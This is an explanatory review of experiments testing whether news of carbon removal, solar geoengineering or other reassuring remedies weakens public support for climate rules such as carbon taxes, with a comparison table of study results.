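People's views on a rule can depend on preferences they already had. In *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025) surveyed German homeowners about the 2023 law that phases out oil and gas heating. Randomly chosen groups who read short, accurate summaries of the law did better on a quiz about it afterwards, but they didn't like it any more and were no more likely to plan a cleaner heating system. People who already wanted environmental policies liked the law better. Those who were keeping fossil heating mostly said that switching was expensive and that their old system still worked well, and neither reason for waiting depends on faith in future inventions.

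None of these experiments tests the whole reverse path, in which people who dislike a rule come to believe more strongly in technology. Campbell and Kay changed the proposed solution and measured belief in the problem. Researchers could test the reverse path by telling a random half of a sample that a strict petrol tax is coming, then asking everyone whether science will solve climate change. If the half who had heard about the tax were more optimistic, dislike of the rule would be producing at least some of the optimism. To test the opposite direction, researchers could tell people about a promising technology and then ask whether they still want the tax.

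## Does hearing about a future technology weaken support? Evidence from experiments

Researchers have also run experiments to test whether faith in technology makes people reluctant to accept climate rules, which surveys alone can't show. They give a randomly chosen group a text about a new technology, then ask everyone whether they support a policy such as a carbon tax. Since chance alone decides who reads the text, a consistent difference between the groups must come from reading it.

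Nearly all of these experiments concern carbon removal or solar geoengineering, and most find that hearing about either one barely changes support for cutting emissions. Support did fall in some experiments, mainly when the technology sounded painless or nearly sufficient.

### Moral hazard and its opposite

Researchers usually use the term "moral hazard" for the worry that hearing about a future technology weakens support for cutting emissions. The term comes from insurance, where it refers to carelessness among people who have cover. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes a version by the legal scholar Albert Lin, which compares geoengineering research to an insurance policy, the government that funds it to the insurer, and the public to the insured. The concern is that news of a technical remedy makes climate change feel less threatening,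 so people see less need for costly emission cuts.

In a 2023 Taipei Times article, the economist Gernot Wagner listed seat belts among the things that invite riskier behaviour. But he added that solar geoengineering might have the opposite effect, because it is so radical that just mentioning it could make people want to cut emissions sooner.

Merk (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, distinguishes two ways that learning about the technology could lead people to do more to cut emissions. If scientists are seriously considering spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight, people might conclude that climate change is worse than they thought. Or they might fear the spraying itself and cut emissions so that nobody ever has to try it. Both effects depend on the technology being frightening, so news of cheap fusion power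 would be unlikely to produce either.

Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, showed each person in a representative British sample one of two arguments, either that geoengineering poses a moral hazard by weakening support for cutting emissions or that it doesn't. People found the moral hazard argument more convincing, but this doesn't show how they would behave. In a climate disaster game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), players acting as policymakers somewhat expected citizens to relax once geoengineering was available, but the players acting as citizens didn't relax.

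Solar geoengineering suits these experiments because few people have heard of it, so researchers can be fairly sure that the comparison group doesn't already know about it. *Not Yet Partisan* (Policy & Politics, 2026) describes a 2022 survey of 3,210 American adults that found extremely limited awareness of the technology.

### Carbon removal and the sense of threat

The best-known evidence for moral hazard comes from a 2017 experiment on carbon removal by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues. They had 984 American adults read about carbon removal in general, one particular method, or neither, and then measured support for policies to cut emissions. EPIC, the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reported in its summary that knowing about such methods could put emission cuts at risk.

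The result is more complicated than that. The researchers found an indirect effect, which they calculated by splitting the influence of the text in two:

total effect = direct effect + (change in perceived threat × effect of perceived threat on support)

Suppose a text about carbon removal lowers people's sense of threat by 0.2 points on a rating scale, and each point of threat goes with 0.5 points more support for climate policy. The indirect effect on support is then −0.1 points. If the text also raises support by 0.08 points in another way, perhaps by making the problem seem solvable, the total effect is only −0.02 points. An indirect effect can therefore exist even when support hardly changes.

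Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found this indirect loss of support among people who read about carbon removal in general, bioenergy with carbon capture, or machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air. The loss was larger among conservatives than liberals, but a positive direct effect sometimes offset part of it. Reading about new forests caused no indirect loss and directly raised conservatives' support. This may be because trees are familiar and don't seem like a technical fix.

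The second half of the calculation, which links feeling threatened to supporting strict policies, is less secure than the first. The experiment randomly assigned who read about carbon removal, but not how threatened people felt. A general outlook that makes people both worried and keen on strict policies could therefore explain part of the correlation.

The same four researchers ran two more experiments in *Moral hazard or not?* (Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2022). They suspected that results differed because some texts described the effects of climate change and others didn't. The first experiment, in a national survey, tested a message about carbon removal alone. The second used four groups to test information about carbon removal and information about heat waves, floods and rising seas, separately and together.

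They mostly found no effect from the carbon removal text. The first experiment could not rule out a very small loss of support, though this depended on whether the analysis adjusted for political ideology. There was also no sign that news of carbon removal alarmed people into greater support. Information about the effects of climate change did make people feel more threatened, which raised their support for policy. In CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), a University of Michigan summary, Hart said that any moral hazard effects are "likely to be very small". The researchers who had reported the original effect also did the second study, so their change of emphasis deserves some weight.

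### Solar geoengineering, with real money and a carbon tax

In March and April 2015, Merk's team gave Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a 50 kg cut in carbon dioxide emissions elsewhere. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about the risks and benefits of stratospheric aerosol injection, the form of solar geoengineering that sprays reflective particles high into the atmosphere. Another group read more about future climate change, so that text length alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

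The group that read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average, compared with 4.22 for those given the extra climate material and 4.59 for those who read about aerosol injection. The differences were not statistically significant. A rough calculation puts the effect of the aerosol text, compared with the basic one, between 0.1 offsets fewer and 1.3 more. After adjusting for other characteristics, Merk reports a significant increase of 0.77 offsets.

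People who thought aerosol injection would work had the most reason to worry less about climate change, but they didn't buy fewer offsets either. Of those who had read about it, 42% said they were more alarmed about climate change and 3% said they were less alarmed. Greater alarm doesn't seem to explain the extra purchases, though, because people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets. Merk's team prefers the explanation that people wanted to keep aerosol injection from becoming necessary. That fits some of the data, but people who didn't object to laboratory research on aerosol injection also bought more.

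Buying an offset is voluntary, so offset purchases provide little evidence about support for binding rules. *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence. The study asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax of $15 a ton. The tax would cost the average person about $10 a month and fund clean energy, clean air and water, and local communities. About half of the participants first read a summary of solar geoengineering.

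Of those who had read the text, 68.7% supported the tax, compared with 65.5% of the others. If the text made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in six. After adjustments, the gap was 3.5 percentage points and statistically significant. It came entirely from people with egalitarian or communitarian views. Support rose from 79.8% to 86.1% among egalitarians and stayed at about 46% among people who favour social hierarchy.

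Both increases depend on adjusting for answers that people gave after reading the text, a flaw that Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*. Merk's team, for example, adjusted for how morally obliged people felt to help limit climate change. If the text changed that feeling, comparing only people who feel equally obliged removes part of the text's effect. In other circumstances, the adjustment can create an effect that isn't there. The unadjusted figures are safer to rely on, and they give no sign that the news weakened support and only a hint that it strengthened it.

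Two other studies found even less of an effect. In *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, Fairbrother (2016) gave a representative British sample a brief introduction to solar geoengineering, which had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. In *In search of weakened resolve*, Austin and Converse (2021) ran eight experiments with a total of 2,514 people, using the kind of information about climate engineering that people might encounter in everyday life. They found no compelling evidence of a strong or reliable effect on commitment to emission cuts.

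An earlier experiment in the United States and Britain, described by the Cultural Cognition Project, also found no support for moral hazard. It reported that news of geoengineering made people less divided over climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, disputed that claim. The experiment also asked people to assess a scientific study, and people who trust the science may still oppose a tax.

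### How much does "no effect" rule out?

A study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to address this with a larger experiment on 2,284 Americans. To make it harder for participants to guess that the study was about climate, they had everyone read one text on abortion and one on gene editing. Participants also read a third text about solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism, depending on their group.

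Participants earned up to 30 pence by correctly answering questions about the texts, and could give the money to one of three charities, including a climate fund. They could also click on a real climate petition. The researchers then asked about a carbon tax and about people's plans to reduce their own emissions, and paid a small bonus designed to reward honest answers.

There were no statistically significant differences between the groups on any of the five outcomes. About 15% of people in every group gave to the climate fund, and about 16% clicked on the petition. Average support for the carbon tax, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.71 among those who had read about solar geoengineering and 3.80 among those who had read about racism.

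The researchers then ran an equivalence test, in which they chose the largest effect they would still call negligible and checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. The data ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the chance of donating and a change of more than 0.21 points in support for the carbon tax.

Those limits are fairly wide, since only about 15% of people donated at all and a fall of 5 percentage points would mean losing a third of the donors. For the carbon tax, the adjusted estimate is a fall in support of 0.08 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.01. The experiment therefore makes a collapse in support very unlikely but does not rule out a slight decline.

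One comparison looks slightly worse for solar geoengineering. People who had read about ordinary emission cuts rated their intention to reduce their own emissions at 3.45, compared with 3.25 for those who had read about solar geoengineering and 3.29 for those who had read about racism. The text on ordinary cuts may therefore have encouraged people, rather than the geoengineering text discouraging them. With five outcomes and three groups, the difference may also be due to chance. But politicians and newspapers have limited room, so a story about a future technology can displace one about ordinary measures, such as insulation, that might have encouraged people.

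### Substitute or supplement

People react to how a technology is described as well as to the technology itself. In a 2019 experiment, Raimi, Maki and colleagues told some Americans that solar geoengineering could work so well that "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change, and support for emission cuts fell. According to Antoan and colleagues, a more moderate description in the same study had no such effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, however, read the study as finding some reduction under every description, with varying size and significance.

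Antoan and colleagues wrote a text about aerosol injection that resembled what experts say, included the risks, and didn't call the technology a substitute for emissions cuts or a supplement to them. On 30 April 2024, they tested it on 2,509 Americans in four groups. One group read about aerosol injection, one about the need to cut emissions, one about both, and one about neither. Everyone then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel-efficiency standards and subsidies for clean energy research.

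None of the texts significantly changed average support. The largest reported estimate, for the two texts together, was a rise of 0.053 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The average covers research subsidies and nuclear power as well as taxes and standards, so it doesn't measure support for binding rules alone.

The text, a balanced account of one drastic remedy, did make people less optimistic about technical remedies in general. They were less likely, by 0.144 standard deviations, to agree that technology could completely solve global warming within 50 years without significant emission cuts. They were also more likely to think that failing to cut emissions now would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies later.

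Technological optimism fell and support for climate policy hardly moved, but this is only weak evidence against the view that optimism strongly suppresses support, because the fall was small. Even if each standard deviation of optimism lowered support by 0.3, a fall of 0.144 standard deviations would raise support by only about 0.04, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, paid for advertisements by a large American environmental group to test different messages on about 340,000 Facebook users. They counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first experiment, advertisements that presented solar geoengineering as part of a rational or sensible climate policy drew about as many likes as advertisements about clean technology.

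The newsletter results fit the paper's title less well. An advertisement about cutting emissions led 2.06% of liberal users to sign up. The share was 0.89% when the advertisement also described solar geoengineering and warned people not to let it distract them, and 1.32% when it gave a similar warning about carbon removal. Sign-ups by moderates fell too, while the changes among conservatives were too small to distinguish from chance.

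The loss of more than half of the sign-ups may reflect moral hazard, but there are other explanations. The advertisements that mentioned a technology were longer and harder to follow. Some asked people to support work on geoengineering instead of emission cuts, which gave anyone who disliked geoengineering a reason not to sign up. And when the researchers asked for likes instead of sign-ups, the solar message with the same warning did better among moderates than the plain one, by 3.56% to 2.55%. Because these results conflict, they don't support a strong conclusion.

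Calling solar geoengineering a "supplement" to emission cuts also obscures a disagreement. Almost everyone who favours research on it says that it should not replace cuts, but Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, points out that many of the arguments for it imply slower cuts. If policy should keep total costs down, and a slower energy transition costs less as long as something else prevents the damage, then a safe way to cool the planet is a reason to take longer. Economic models used to find the cheapest path lead to the same conclusion. Nordhaus wrote in 1993 that geoengineering could reduce both climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

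A person can sincerely regard a technology as a supplement to emissions cuts and still want the strict rules to come later. These experiments measured whether people supported cutting emissions, but delay is mostly about timing, and none of them seems to have asked when a carbon tax should start or how quickly it should rise.

### When the news is reassuring

Spraying particles into the stratosphere is an unusual example of technical progress because it frightens people. A minister's message about better batteries or cleaner fuels is much more appealing. Fewer experiments have tested such messages, and their results are less reassuring.

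Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens (2014) had some people read that science was progressing rapidly and would soon control environmental problems, while others read a text that questioned such progress. The confident text made people's attitudes and behaviour less environmentally friendly. The researchers think it made the world seem more orderly, so people felt less need to act themselves. The study didn't test support for a particular law.

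Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) tested the effect of good news about emissions rather than about inventions. People who read that the world was making progress in slowing its emissions were less motivated to help limit climate change than people who read a pessimistic message. The good news seems to have lowered their motivation mainly by making them less distressed. A year later, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for carbon removal, in which people see climate change as less of a threat.

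Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) ran a laboratory game in which players decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions, which helped everyone. They varied how well solar geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. The prospect of geoengineering generally made players cooperate more on emission cuts, but contributions fell significantly as the technology became more effective and less uncertain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to cut less, while those it could harm cut more, to reduce its role.

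If voters behave like those players, the null results on solar geoengineering may depend on the technology being crude and risky. A technology that really worked, or that people believed would work, could make voters less willing to pay for emission cuts. People are right to spend less on the alternatives once a cheap and safe remedy is available, but doing so while the remedy is only promised is harmful.

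### Household savings and a painless nudge

Two further studies don't involve inventions at all, but they test the same suspicion that an easy remedy makes a costly rule look unnecessary.

Seth Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had reduced their electricity use after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy, without telling them anything new about the climate or technology. Those people were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. Reporting their efforts seems to have made them see individual action as more important relative to government regulation, and energy and the environment as less pressing.

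David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found across six experiments that introducing a green energy default reduced support for a substantial carbon tax, although a government can adopt both. Under the default, households receive renewable electricity unless they ask for something else. This is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. It costs little but achieves much less than the tax.

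The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. They tested this by telling participants how little the nudge would achieve and by making the tax look less expensive. Participants then liked the nudge as much as before, but it no longer reduced support for the tax.

A promise of future technology could plausibly work like that nudge. In his 2007 column, Lomborg offers readers a choice between an unreasonable tax and a cheap research programme, without saying how many tonnes of emissions the research would prevent by any given year. The experiments suggest that a writer who wanted support for both policies could state what the research would achieve in the next decade and how much an ordinary household would pay under the tax. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real technology programme.

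### The results side by side

The table leaves out the mechanisms and gives the main outcome of each study.

| Study | Participants | What they heard about | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2017 | 984 Americans | carbon removal | support for climate policies | indirect fall through lower perceived threat |
| Hart and colleagues, 2022 | Americans, two experiments | carbon removal | support for climate policies | mostly none, possibly a very small fall |
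| Merk, 2016 | 658 Germans | solar geoengineering | offsets bought with €10 | 0.59 more, not significant; 0.77 more with adjustments |
| Fairbrother, 2016 | representative British sample | solar geoengineering | willingness to pay energy taxes | none for most people |
| Cherry and colleagues, 2021 | 1,571 Americans | solar geoengineering | vote on a carbon tax | up 3.2 points, not significant; up 3.5 with adjustments |
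| Austin and Converse, 2021 | 2,514 people, eight experiments | climate engineering | commitment to emission cuts | no strong or reliable effect |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024 | 2,284 Americans | solar geoengineering | donations, petition, carbon tax, intentions | no significant effect |
| Merk and Wagner, 2024 | about 340,000 Facebook users | both technologies | likes and newsletter sign-ups | likes mixed; fewer sign-ups by liberals and moderates |
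| Antoan and colleagues, 2025 | 2,509 Americans | solar geoengineering | support for eight policies | no significant effect |
| Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026 | players in a laboratory game | solar geoengineering | contributions to emission cuts | up overall, but lower as the technology improves |
| Meijers and Rutjens, 2014 | several experiments | rapid scientific progress | environmental attitudes and behaviour | fall |
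| Hornsey and Fielding, 2016 | readers of contrasting messages | progress in slowing emissions | motivation to limit climate change | lower than after a pessimistic message |
| Werfel, 2017 | over 14,000 people in Japan | their own energy saving | support for a carbon tax increase | fall |
| Hagmann and colleagues, 2019 | six experiments | a green energy default | support for a carbon tax | fall, until people learned its small effect and the tax looked cheaper |

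No published meta-analysis seems to combine these experiments, and combining them well would be hard because their outcomes range from a Facebook like to a vote on a tax.

The drops in support in the table occur mostly with remedies that sound harmless, such as scientific progress, household savings and an automatic electricity tariff. Experiments on solar geoengineering, which sounds dangerous, mostly find no detectable effect, with a few hints of greater support. Results for carbon removal are somewhere in between. This pattern fits the idea that support weakens when a remedy reassures people but not when it frightens them.

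The studies also differ in what they asked people to do. Hagmann and colleagues presented the nudge and the tax as two policies that a government could adopt at once, which invites people to trade one for the other. Most of the geoengineering studies only gave people something to read. This difference between choosing a policy and reading about a technology could partly explain why harmless and frightening remedies had different effects.

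For solar geoengineering, the effects are near zero whether the outcome is taxes, donations or general policy support. There is also no sign of moral hazard when the outcome is real money spent on offsets. The indirect effects are changes in an intermediate step, which can occur without any change in the final outcome.

Findings about particular groups are the least reliable. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues found greater support only among egalitarians and communitarians, many of whom are probably liberals. Antoan and colleagues found slightly more support among people who weren't liberal or weren't very worried about the climate, though those differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Liberals may already support climate policy so strongly that no text could raise their support much. That could explain the second result but not the first, and chance could explain both.

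Some of the researchers also have a stake in the subject, since people who want to study geoengineering would like to find that talking about it does no harm. Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program, which Wagner co-directed, helped fund the Facebook study, and a University of Chicago initiative on climate engineering contributed $5,000 to Antoan and colleagues' survey. Antoan and colleagues, like Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, published their analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to select only favorable results.

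### A few minutes of reading

In most of these experiments, people read about a page and answered questions straight afterwards. A voter may hear from trusted politicians for 20 years that hydrogen cars or fusion power are on the way. That repetition might have a stronger effect than a single reading, or the effect might wear off completely.

The effects of longer exposure are hard to study. Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, followed people through a six-week online course on carbon removal. Of the 366 who answered the first survey, the researchers could match only 29 to answers given at the end of the course. These 29 had chosen the course because they were already interested in climate solutions. They became both more accepting and more critical of carbon removal, which suggests that learning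 more about a technology needn't make people complacent.

Once a technology becomes a party issue, the source of a message about it may affect support more than the content. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, varied the source and framing of messages shown to 2,123 American voters. Whether the source belonged to the voter's own party had far more influence on support for solar geoengineering than whether the message described it as a supplement, a substitute or a moral hazard. They didn't measure support for emission cuts, but a party leader who presents a technology as a reason to drop a tax could well persuade people whom a neutral paragraph would not.

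Most of the choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and the real ones involved small sums. Giving away 30 pence that a researcher has just handed over is very different from paying a carbon tax every month. People who support a $15 tax in a survey may also vote against it after a campaign about petrol prices, whether or not they have heard about geoengineering.

The choice of technologies also limits what we can learn from the experiments. Ministers and carmakers promise electric cars, e-fuels, hydrogen and better reactors, but the experiments provide little evidence of how those promises affect support for a product standard or a ban on new boilers. No experiment seems to have tested whether hearing that artificial intelligence will solve climate change makes people less willing to accept rules now.

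Companies and politicians may be a greater concern than voters. A power company can put off closing a coal plant because it expects to buy carbon removal later, whatever the public thinks. *Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers consider the risk of such delays overstated. A politician can use the technology as an argument even if it persuades few voters. In 2008, while Congress was debating a climate bill, Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, argued that a cheap technical remedy allowed the country to ease off emission cuts, according to *Geoengineering*.

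Experiments on decision-makers are rare. Hagmann and colleagues ran one of their six experiments with people involved in policymaking, and introducing the nudge reduced support for a carbon tax in that group too.
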